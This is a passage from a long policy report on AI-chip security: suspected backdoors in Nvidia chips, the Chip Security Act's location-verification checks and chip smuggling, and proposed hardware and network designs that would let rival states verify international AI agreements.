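They concluded that the failures of 2023 came mostly from the chips rather than from poor images. In every chip generation, they found cells that do different things but look the same, or almost the same, in the images. The problem was worst at 28 nanometres. The changes in the 2023 test had not exploited these resemblances, so a method could find all 40 and still miss a more carefully chosen one. Dorschel and colleagues demonstrated this by adding to a small processor's design a backdoor that the images would not have revealed. More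 expensive imaging or electrical tests might expose some such alterations. They recommend that designers of sensitive chips avoid the look-alike cells, which they say would make the chips only slightly larger or slower.

All of these experiments used chips much less advanced than the H20. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips of that family with a process it sells as 4-nanometre, several generations beyond the smallest chip in the test, and no one has published a comparable study of an AI chip. The experiments also test only for changes made to a trusted design on its way to the factory or inside it. That would help Nvidia check TSMC's work, but it doesn't address the CAC's question, because Chinese buyers suspected Nvidia itself. A backdoor that Nvidia had put into the design would appear in both the design files and the silicon, so the two would match. To find it, engineers would have to work out what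 the whole design does, and then do the same for the software that runs the chip, which Nvidia can update after any inspection.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed safeguards from design through manufacture and found that none is sufficient on its own. It proposes combining several, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips and neutral bodies to carry them out. Such checks came too late for the H20, which Nvidia had already made and sold. Other proposals for AI agreements try to avoid having to trust the chip at all.

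### What Nvidia's denial was worth

Nvidia would have issued the same denial if the charge had been true, so the denial alone proves little. It carries some weight because Nvidia had a lot to lose by lying. China accounted for $17 billion, or 13%, of its sales in the financial year that ended in January 2025, and proof of a backdoor would have frightened customers in other countries too. Crypto AG also had customers to lose, but the intelligence services that secretly owned it valued reading customers' messages more than the business. No public evidence suggests that Nvidia is in that position, and it has spent years lobbying against the controls that the CAC accused it of hiding.

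Reber could deny with some authority that the H20's design held a backdoor, but he could not know what everyone who handled a chip between the factory and the customer had done to it. Cisco had the same problem with its routers. The H200's detour through the United States added more handlers. Reber's denial, made in August 2025, also does not cover what Congress may require of later chips.

The accusation was no easier to test, because the CAC did not say which function it suspected, how it supposedly worked or what evidence would clear the chip. The CAC is not known to have announced any result. Nvidia therefore could not refute the charge or meet a stated standard, and each Chinese buyer had to judge the risk for itself. Many seem to have accepted the risk. In November 2026 Chen Jing, a Chinese technology analyst, told Global Times that the H20s and H200s already in China could sustain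 companies' current operations for another six to 12 months.

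## The Chip Security Act: location checks required by law

The Chip Security Act would order the Commerce Department to require a way of checking that nobody has diverted exported AI chips to countries such as China. The checks would be public and would apply to lawful buyers as well as suspects, unlike the trackers that agents reportedly hid in server shipments. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Act in May 2025 with Bill Foster as his Democratic co-lead. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas sponsors the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group that supports the bill. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025, it cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and the Act was one of those calls. In early December 2026 the Act was not yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to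 put it in the annual defence bill.

### What the committee's text requires

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged Super Micro's co-founder with diverting servers. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* reported a 42–0 vote, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote.

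The committee's text defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include software, firmware (the low-level code that operates a device), hardware and physical security measures. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, quotes the main provisions. A mechanism could be a periodic audit or inventory at the place where the chips are supposed to be. It could also be a company's own attestation or a location signal from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). One mechanism is enough, and the Commerce Department decides which. Commerce could therefore satisfy the bill without any change to the chips, although the bill is often described as a tracking mandate.

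The committee also gave Commerce more time than the original bill had, as Rehman's comparison of the two versions shows.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on exported chips begin | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| Commerce issues a rule on reporting failed checks | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Commerce finishes assessing stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
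| Stronger mechanisms become compulsory | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them, within two years of the assessment |

If the president signed the bill in December 2026, basic checks would be due by December 2027 at the latest, but stronger ones might not arrive until December 2030, if Commerce required them at all. The basic checks need only be reliable "to the maximum extent practicable" and use techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law, which gives a cautious department a lot of discretion.

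The reporting rule may matter as much as the checks. Companies would have to tell BIS, Commerce's export control bureau, whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. They would also have to report signs of tampering. This is one advantage of an open check over a hidden tracker, which may have stopped transmitting because its battery died. Under the Act, a chip that stopped responding would be a reason to investigate, so a smuggler who disabled the check would draw attention to the chip.

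Honest customers would trigger reports too. Suppose a million chips were subject to checks and one in 100 failed for an innocent reason, such as a network fault that nobody fixed in time. BIS would receive 10,000 reports. It already has too few staff to follow a trail through many companies and countries, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out, so the reports would help only if it could separate the innocent failures from the suspicious ones.

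Rehman's strongest criticism concerns the word "periodic", because people can prepare for an inspection if they can predict when it will happen. Nuclear inspectors also make random or short-notice visits for this reason. The alleged use of dummy servers and swapped serial-number stickers in the Super Micro case supports the criticism, because the same tricks could defeat a periodic inventory. However, the definition does not prevent Commerce from requiring surprise visits.

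The provisions that Rehman quotes are about detecting diversion, and none of them calls for a kill switch that could disable a chip. The Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm supports the bill, says that locating a chip by a timed signal creates no backdoor or kill switch. But timed signals are only one of the permitted mechanisms, and in the second stage Commerce could choose "enhanced" mechanisms that Congress has not yet seen. Unless the final text rules it out, a later official could argue that these include a way to disable stolen chips.

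### The route through the defence bill

Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy, every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers use it to carry measures that might stall on their own. In July 2026 they moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills, and Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips.

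Inclusion was not assured, since a comparable measure, the Gain AI Act, was dropped from the 2025 defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. Nvidia was in a weaker position a year later. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 over a personal relationship that had raised national security concerns, returned 11 days later, and was then questioned by congressional committees. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that the affair had revived the three bills. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, the problem the Act is meant to address.

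Shortly before that hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to attach all three bills. Politico called this his first sign of support, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). As of 4 December, the leaders had not released the final text. Negotiators had already softened the MATCH Act's servicing rules, so the Chip Security Act's deadlines and other terms could also differ from the March version.

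Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the president to sign whatever the defence bill contains because Trump wants the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, was more cautious and put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%.

### Locating a chip by timing a signal

The most widely discussed of the permitted checks, which CNAS described in 2024, times a chip's reply to a server in a known place. The chip can be no farther from the server than the signal could travel in half the round-trip time.

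Suppose the signal's round trip takes 20 milliseconds, or at most 10 milliseconds each way. Light in ordinary glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which puts the chip within about 2,000 kilometres. Some links are faster, but nothing travels faster than light in a vacuum, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. The chip therefore cannot be more than 3,000 kilometres away, whatever equipment its owner has.

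If the server is in Singapore, a 2,000-kilometre radius covers Malaysia, Thailand, much of Indonesia and the southern tip of the Chinese island of Hainan. Shenzhen, on the mainland, is about 2,600 kilometres away, inside the 3,000-kilometre outer limit. A 20-millisecond reply cannot prove that the chip is outside China, but a 5-millisecond reply can, because the chip must then be within 500 kilometres if the signal travels by fibre and within 750 kilometres even at the speed of light. Replies to several servers narrow the area further, since the chip must lie inside every circle.

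Cables bend and network equipment adds delay, so a chip is usually much closer than the limit. The method's main attraction is that delay can only make a chip look farther away than it is. A chip in Malaysia on a slow connection might fail to prove that it is there, but a chip in Shenzhen cannot answer a Singapore server in less than about 17 milliseconds. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concedes that timing is much less precise than GPS but considers it harder to falsify.

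The timing shows only that something replied from within that distance. To show that the right chip replied, the chip has to sign its answer with a secret key, such as the one built into Nvidia's H100, and the signature is reliable only if the key stays secure. Nvidia's location tool, Fleet Intelligence, relies on signed reports that the company supports only on its newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Voltgrid News also reports a warning that well-resourced adversaries might still make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

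### How many chips smugglers have moved

Nobody knows how many chips have reached China illegally. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that indictments and journalism had exposed more than ten smuggling schemes. The chips smuggled in those schemes give a minimum for the total. According to one estimate cited in the same interview, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

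Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) measured computing power instead of counting chips. It estimated that smugglers had moved the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s to China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Documented cases add up to nearly 300,000, roughly the bottom of the range, and the higher figures include smuggling that Epoch inferred investigators had missed. The estimate is hard to compare directly with a count of chips, because one newer chip can have the computing power of several H100s.

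AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* recounts press reports of a market vendor in Shenzhen arranging a shipment worth more than $100 million, and of more than 8,000 AI chips reaching Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. In *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), Mishel Kondi of C4ADS, a Washington research organisation, uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace probable routes into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. As the university purchases show, some buyers do not use a false address, and a location check adds little when records already show that the chips are in China.

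The Act would apply when a company exports a chip or transfers it abroad. It would not cover the hundreds of thousands of chips already smuggled, and smugglers could rush to move more before the first deadline.

### The Georgetown study

In October 2026 Feldgoise and his CSET colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published a study of which location checks are worth requiring. They compared on-site inspections, inspections of chips that customers mail in, video inspections, companies' inventory software, and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, inference from the networks a chip connects to, and signal timing, which CSET calls ping-based location verification.

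CSET assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. CSET recommends that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets the criteria. Under that approach, Commerce would have to reject inventory software and probably a company's unsupported attestation, although the committee's text leaves both possible.

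The researchers then compared the value for money of the two remaining methods, physical inspections and timing. They simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and how many diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timing in any scenario. Running so many scenarios guards against a wrong guess about any one input, such as the cost of an inspector's trip. It cannot correct an assumption that every scenario shares, and there is no record of a working national scheme to check the model against. The result is still strong evidence about relative cost, because sending people to data centres on several continents is expensive and a signal costs almost nothing once the servers are running.

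CSET does not present timing checks as a complete answer. They are accurate to about 20 miles at best, Voltgrid News reported, so they cannot reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. Parts of the Malaysian state of Johor are within that distance of Singapore, so a check might not show which country a chip is in. Timing checks also cannot show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rented computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, the chips would stay there and the checks would correctly place them in Malaysia. The AI Overwatch Act contains separate provisions on that kind of remote access.

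Feldgoise therefore said the benefit would be leads for investigators and higher costs for smugglers, but that it was impossible to know how much smuggling those costs would deter. CSET would keep physical inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on chips that fail the timing check. Timing checks can cover many chips often, and inspectors can check on the few that seem to be missing.

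### Whether the industry could do it

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a chipmakers' trade body whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review on 12 November that when he discussed the technical questions with Nvidia's representatives in private, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this."

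Foster sponsors the bill and said that Nvidia never put this in writing. The company did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. His account would be weak evidence on its own, but Nvidia's later conduct supports it. On 30 November the company said it would require its location tool for neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips and lets customers prove to BIS auditors what chips they have and where they are. Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what would happen to customers who refused. Supporters can also point to earlier tests. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, mentions demonstrations of timing checks on H100s.

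The trade body and Foster could both be right, since Nvidia may be able to build the system the bill envisages even if nobody has tested it. A demonstration on a few machines does not show how often checks would fail across hundreds of data centres, or how well they would withstand an adversary. The committee's one-year deadline looks reasonable for the simpler methods. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* gives policymakers a menu of checks that would take about a year to put in place.

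Other critics doubt that the data would reveal much even if the system worked. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, and that location does not show whether a chip in Singapore is serving an American company's regional customers or training a model for an intermediary with Chinese ties. The first objection does not apply to the bill, which does not require real-time tracking. The second is sound, and CSET makes the same point about users. But an investigator who learned that a chip sold to Singapore had stopped responding from there would still know more than BIS knows now.

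### What buyers would have to accept

Supporters say the Act would also help honest buyers. The Center for AI Safety argues that, without location checks, BIS must either restrict sales broadly, which pushes customers towards Chinese chips, or approve them and let many chips be diverted. With checks, it argues, BIS could approve more sales. CNAS (2025) recommended software that would let a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China. The owner would benefit from such a check, as an honest state benefits from demonstrating compliance with a treaty.

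The Center for AI Safety also rejects the charge that the checks are spyware. Timing software would not reveal which models a chip trains or what data it processes, and companies such as Nvidia already collect more intrusive information from their customers, including power consumption and temperature. The comparison is fair regarding the data but ignores who receives it. A European hospital may let its supplier monitor server temperatures and still object when a failed check triggers a report to the US government. Discussing the 2025 version, CSIS asked whether such measures would preserve foreign trust in American technology, which no one can answer before the rules exist.

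Nvidia's arguments against secret controls apply only partly to a location check required by law. Buyers would know about the check but could not buy the chip without it, so it would meet the knowledge part of Reber's test but not the consent part. His warning about hackers also applies less strongly, because a hacker who subverted a timing check could learn roughly where a chip was or falsify its answer, which is less harmful than using a kill switch to stop a hospital's scanner. The check would still add code that can use the chip's secret key, and that code would need protection.

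Foster told MIT Technology Review that in 2027 he intended to propose requiring a licence to operate an advanced GPU. A system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. Whoever issued the licence could presumably withdraw it, which is close to what Nvidia means by a kill switch. Foster's idea is not part of the Chip Security Act, but a foreign ministry deciding on a ten-year purchase would have to consider what later Congresses might add to the location checks.

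### The Clipper chip as a precedent

American officials have tried before to put a declared government function into a commercial chip. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the NSA's Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while giving the government access to them. The Commerce Department's standards institute and the Treasury would each hold half of each chip's unique key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves.

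The NSA kept the cipher, Skipjack, secret. The government let a few outside cryptographers examine it in 1993, and they reported no significant weakness, but no one else could check their finding. Splitting the keys did little for foreign customers, because the same government held both halves. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could keep the chip's encryption while defeating the government's access, so the chip offered little even to the police it was meant to help.

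AT&T built the Clipper chip into a telephone security device. Buying the device was voluntary, few people did, and the government was its main customer. Anyone who wanted private communications could use encryption software that gave no one else a key. The project had effectively ended by 1996, and the NSA declassified Skipjack, the chip's encryption algorithm, two years later.

A location check is much less intrusive than a key to someone's telephone calls, and the principle behind the timing method is public, so any buyer can measure a round trip and do the arithmetic. But location checks share the weaknesses that hurt Clipper. Nvidia controls the software that signs a chip's replies, and the provisions Rehman quotes send failure reports to one government's export office, with no role for the countries where the chips are.

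Buyers are less free to refuse location checks than they were to refuse Clipper, because Nvidia has few rivals and most of them are American companies subject to the same law. Refusal in China would also matter less to the Act's sponsors than Clipper's failure did to its designers, since the sponsors want fewer advanced chips to go there. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three bills, said every exported chip "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". The scheme needs cooperation from customers in places such as Malaysia and Singapore, where a buyer who objected to the check could delay repairs, dispute reports or turn inspectors away.

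One optional provision would let Commerce keep a record of the location and user of every advanced chip exported. Rehman wants the record made compulsory, partly because it could later help verify an AI treaty by giving inspectors a starting list of American chips abroad. But China would be asked to rely on a list that its rival compiled, that it could not audit, and that left out chips inside the United States.

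## Proposals for monitoring that rival states could both inspect

Under the Chip Security Act, the US government would choose the checks and receive the reports. That may be enough for an export rule, but it would not satisfy a rival that had signed a treaty. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published designs for monitoring that the United States and China could both examine and that each could rely on even if the other wanted to cheat. Nobody can fully examine a finished AI chip without destroying it, so the designs try to reduce how much either state has to trust the chip.

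### Putting the monitor beside the chip

Harack and colleagues doubt that rivals could soon agree on new monitoring functions inside AI chips. Companies such as Nvidia and Huawei might have to help design them, and the new chips would take several years to make up much of the world's stock. The researchers have more confidence in separate devices, placed in a data centre's network or around groups of chips. Such a device has one narrow job and can use older, simpler circuits, so the two states could make it together or test finished examples. The researchers think designing, building and installing these devices might take as little as several months of concentrated work.

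One such proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), would place a secure processor next to the AI chip to apply agreed rules to the chip's work. Because the added processor does the checking, the chip itself can be an old model or one too complicated to inspect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) from the research organisation RAND, explains that early versions emphasised sealed servers that would refuse forbidden work, while a later one emphasised recording the data that chips exchange. Ansari considers FlexHEGs the most comprehensive architecture for verification but lists them among the technologies that still need research and development.

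Most of these designs depend on cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string of digits that a computer calculates from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, but in practice nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash or find a different file with the same hash. A state can therefore give its rival the hash of an AI model while keeping the model secret. If the state later submits a model for testing, the rival can check that it is the same model by comparing the hashes.

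### Two data centres, one of them neutral

In the Oxford study's main plan, the Prover keeps running its own data centre. Inspectors from the other side first confirm that the building holds the declared equipment and nothing else. They return when the Prover replaces hardware and for random or challenge inspections, while cameras and other sensors watch for tampering between visits. A data centre is easier to open to inspectors than a missile factory, because an inspector who walks past the racks learns little about what they compute. Harack and colleagues advise states to make inspection easier still by keeping AI chips away from secret weapons projects.

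The data centre then produces hashes of its work, including the models, data and code. It could use confidential computing, a feature of Nvidia's recent chips that keeps data unreadable even to the machine's operator and lets outsiders confirm which program is running. Alternatively, jointly checked network equipment could store a full copy of the traffic for the Prover and send only the hashes to the Verifier. The states could use both methods, so that if one had a flaw, the other would still work.

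Hashes show that nobody has changed the data, but not whether the work obeyed the rules. To check this, the Prover would send the encrypted data to a second data centre that both sides had inspected, preferably in a neutral country. Nothing would enter or leave without both sides' consent. Software there would confirm that the data matched the earlier hashes, run the agreed tests, release the result and delete the data. The Verifier would learn whether a model had passed without seeing the model or its training data. Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers if it feared an attack on the building.

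The study suggests that states could start building the neutral centre immediately, but it identifies no public solution to the centre's security problems. It also identifies no civilian AI data centre that experts believe could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong hacking capabilities. The neutral centre would be an unusually attractive target because it would briefly hold both sides' secrets. The study calls the centre's feasibility "a major crux for the future of AI verification".

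Of the other parts, confidential computing is on sale, but Nvidia did not intend the version in the H100's generation to resist sophisticated physical attacks. The network equipment uses familiar technology, though nobody knows how hard or expensive it would be to install at this scale. The study estimates that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

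### Open equipment, secret questions

Harack and colleagues want the testing equipment and software to be as open as possible, so that many people can look for flaws, while each state keeps some of the test questions secret. Even American and Chinese engineers working together might miss a flaw, as experts did when they approved the missile-counting scheme in which Simmons found a hidden channel. The study therefore suggests letting other countries, companies and civil society groups examine the designs, with large cash prizes for anyone who finds a serious flaw.

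Secret questions worry the Prover because a test might be a disguised attempt to copy the model. Under the study's plan, both sides would read the code that handles the tests before it ran, and the Prover could refuse code it considered dangerous. Baker and colleagues add that this code could limit its output to pass or fail, and could let a test run the model without reading the model's weights, the numbers a rival would need to copy it.

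If the Verifier explains its test fully, a cheating Prover can prepare for it, but if it explains too little, the Prover has a reason to refuse. Harack and colleagues say it is unclear how bargaining over this would end, at least for the Prover's algorithms, which may be its most sensitive secret. They suggest that outside experts could develop public methods for checking that a private test does what its owner claims. As a last resort, a few human assessors could inspect the secret material and then live apart from most of society for a time.

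### Six layers of checks

Baker, who wrote the 2023 study of nuclear verification, and his RAND co-authors looked for ways to combine different kinds of checks. They limited their plan to AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Organisations would declare their large clusters and what they used them for, including the models, data and code, through technology that kept the details confidential. The Verifier would then have to establish four things:

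- the Prover has described its declared work truthfully
- that work complies with the rules
- known data centres are not also doing undeclared work
- there are no hidden clusters

A cheater would pick whichever of the four was easiest to get around, so the system would be only about as strong as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle cover all four.

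| Layer | What it would provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | The Verifier may not trust the chips' makers |
| Network taps | A record of data passing between chips, to compare with declarations | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Sensors, such as power meters | An estimate of total computing, to compare with declarations | Readings are approximate |
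| Whistleblower programmes | Confidential reports from staff | A cheat may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews with staff | Admissions or inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the Prover's help | Other countries can hardly check it |

The layers reinforce one another if they fail for different reasons. In an example from the Oxford study, a cheater has a 20% chance of beating one mechanism and a 5% chance of beating another. If the two are independent, the chance of beating both is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%. The advantage shrinks if the mechanisms share a weakness, for example if the same company supplied parts for both.

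The RAND paper is most sceptical about the layer inside the chips. It draws on interviews with 18 specialists and finds that security features in leading chips had a mixed record at best. Intel counted 55 weaknesses that researchers found in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's versions of these technologies. Many hardware flaws cannot be repaired after manufacture. Replacing 4 million chips, roughly the number Nvidia shipped for data centres in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

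Network taps and sensors could be added to existing chips, but they would sit beside a rival's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues warn that whoever designs the devices could include hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. They want both sides to use the same simple, public design and perhaps develop it jointly. The Prover would oversee manufacture, scan the finished devices, take a random sample apart and limit what the devices could transmit. To guard against tampering, the Verifier would rely on suppliers it trusted and on enclosures that showed signs of interference. Under START, inspectors and their hosts divided the checks on neutron detectors in a similar way.

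The paper also proposes small "trusted clusters" to analyse what the devices record. The Verifier would supply and run the computers, while the Prover would control the surrounding room and everything that left it. Fitting a device to each AI chip would mean making and installing millions, although one for each server rack might be enough if the parties accepted less precision. More undeclared computing could then go unnoticed, which becomes more serious as better algorithms reduce the computing a violation needs.

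### What checking 300 devices would show

Suppose someone has altered a fraction p of the monitoring devices, and taking a device apart always reveals an alteration. The chance of finding at least one altered device by taking apart n devices chosen at random is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 1% of devices are altered, each check has a 99% chance of turning up an unaltered one. The chance of 300 unaltered devices in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so checking 300 gives inspectors about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered device. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, gives this calculation and points out that the number of checks does not grow with the number of devices, so 300 would be enough for 100,000 devices or a million. But if only one device in 1,000 is altered, 300 checks give just a 26% chance of finding one, and inspectors need about 3,000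 to reach 95%.

If only one device in 10,000 is altered, checking 300 gives a 3% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would require taking apart 9,500. If the examination destroyed the devices, only 500 would be left to install. Sampling therefore cannot protect a cluster that a single altered device would expose, as Harack and colleagues warned.

Sampling therefore helps the Verifier more than the Prover. The Verifier is mainly looking for large violations, which take thousands of chips and many months, so it can check repeatedly. If each month's checks had a 20% chance of catching the violation, the chance of catching it within a year would be 93%. The Prover fears the theft of a model, which need happen only once, and finding the faulty device a month later would not undo the theft.

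### Letting each side trust only its own computers

Naci Cankaya's 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tries to avoid this problem. MIRI, an American organisation, wants governments to agree to halt the most advanced AI development, so it has a strong interest in showing that rivals could verify such an agreement. Cankaya argues that rivals do not need a chip they both trust, and advises researchers to give much lower priority to building one. He writes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades on shared electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

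In his design, each state relies only on computers it has supplied. The only parts both sides must be able to inspect are the enclosures, the one-way optical links, and the splitters that copy the light from one optical fibre into two. None of these parts contains computing circuits. The simplest splitter is a pair of glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

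The system would record everything first and examine a small part of it later. A tap supplied by the Verifier would sit on the link between a group of AI servers and the outside world and hash all the data that passed. The Prover would keep the data itself, along with a list identifying each stretch of it, such as an answer to a user or a file download. A splitter would give the Prover a copy of the tap's output. The Prover would recalculate the hashes to confirm that the tap had sent nothing else, then relay them to the Verifier, whose equipment would check that the relay had changed nothing.

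This checks every message, whereas taking devices apart checks only a sample of devices. If one tap in 10,000 sent something extra, the Prover would see the difference in its output. The method works because a tap that must send a correct hash has no choice about what to send, unlike a sender using the signatures in which Simmons hid information. Any signature attached to the hash would have to be equally predictable.

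Later, the Verifier would choose some of the hashes at random. The Prover would have to feed the matching data into a sealed room inside its own data centre. The room would hold at least three small groups of computers, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. Each group would rerun the work and check it against the rules. If the three groups did not all agree, no result would leave the room and an investigation would begin.

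No confidential data would leave the building, even in encrypted form. Cankaya therefore avoids the hardest part of the Oxford plan, which is moving encrypted data to a neutral country. However, every monitored data centre would need its own sealed room, and each room would be another place where secrets could leak to the Verifier. He says there is practically no tolerance for such leaks, because the rooms would process the models themselves. He mentions fewer, shared rooms as an alternative, but these would again require moving data between buildings.

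The three groups of computers must also not share a flaw, so they would need different suppliers and largely different software. Rivals would have to agree on the third party. Guards, cameras and inspections would still be necessary, since the design depends on the taps being wired correctly and not tampered with.

The system would also have to handle honest mistakes. A mismatch could come from a hardware fault, a software error or cheating, and the Verifier could not tell which from the alarm alone. If the Verifier treated every fault as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, but if it were too tolerant, a cheater could pass off violations as faults. Cankaya wants the parties to measure typical error rates beforehand and agree on how to investigate mismatches. Baker and colleagues list possible steps, including a request for clarification, a focused inquiry, closer monitoring, a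 temporary pause of the cluster and partial penalties.

Cankaya also considers zero-knowledge proofs, which could eventually replace the sealed rooms. These show mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the data behind it. Researchers needed about 800 seconds on one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, to prove a single answer from a medium-sized model. Cankaya estimates that 100 such chips could check about 11,000 of the 17 billion requests that a fleet of 200,000 chips answers each day. If every check passed, the Verifier could be 95% confident that at most 0.028% of all requests had broken the rules.

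That would be strong evidence against large-scale violations. But 0.028% of 17 billion is nearly 5 million requests a day, so it would be little evidence of compliance with a rule that one request could break, such as a ban on helping someone design a biological weapon.

### Intelligence agencies as one layer

None of the three designs depends on secret devices in the other side's equipment. Two of them do give intelligence agencies a part.

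Harack and colleagues think espionage and hacking are unlikely to give a state reliable, continuing access to everything a rival's data centres compute. They would use intelligence mainly to look for undeclared sites.

Baker and colleagues give intelligence a larger role, as a complete layer that could provide evidence on all four claims. It needs no new technology and no consent from the Prover. They also call it more adversarial than the other layers and say its effectiveness is unclear. A third country would struggle to check what an agency reported, but it might trust the United States and China to expose each other's cheating, since each would gain from doing so. This reasoning is weaker if both powers prefer to keep quiet. Washington, for example, might stay silent about a Chinese violation to protect a source.

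The paper proposes leaving spying to national agencies. The IAEA has often learned of violations from governments, and authorising an international body to spy would expose states to an additional intelligence risk. UNSCOM's inspectors eavesdropped in Iraq, which made it easier to accuse them of working for Washington.

Intelligence gathering can also protect the other layers, because anyone tampering with a chip or a monitoring device would need help from engineers, who might reveal it. Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, not counting those at Microsoft, and Google DeepMind's paper on the first Gemini models lists 1,254. A violation would need fewer people, and the number will fall as AI systems do more of the engineering.

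### Warnings about abuse

Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. Restricting it to very large projects keeps inspectors away from ordinary computers but may miss smaller, dangerous uses of a powerful model. The paper suggests limiting whistleblower programmes and interviews to narrow, agreed questions. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but the authors decline to recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

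The paper is particularly careful about devices that can enforce a rule as well as check it. A chip or server that blocked unapproved work would be useful against hidden data centres because it would work wherever it was. It would also resemble the kill switch that Nvidia's Reber condemned. The paper suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Alternatively, the Prover could issue the approvals itself while the Verifier watched without a veto.

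Who issues the approvals also affects what happens if the agreement collapses. Harack and colleagues point out that a Prover with its own approval system could leave and keep all its chips running. If the Verifier issued the approvals, the Prover would lose much more by leaving, but the Verifier might also be able to switch off the Prover's chips for unrelated reasons. The researchers suggest that two states might accept this if each had the same power over the other, as nuclear powers accept that each can destroy the other. Countries may find this hard to accept if their hospitals and banks depend on the chips.

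Network taps have a similar problem, because police and security services already use them for surveillance. Cankaya cites a device for legally authorised interception in use at about 100 American service providers. This is evidence that taps work on a large scale, but also shows why a rival would want proof that a tap could send out only hashes.

### Pilots and prototypes

The British government's AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. According to Baker and colleagues, the partners used confidential computing to run AI safety evaluations while keeping sensitive information private. The pilot shows that a government agency and a developer can run evaluations this way with existing technology, but not that the technology would resist a hostile state, since the partners were cooperating.

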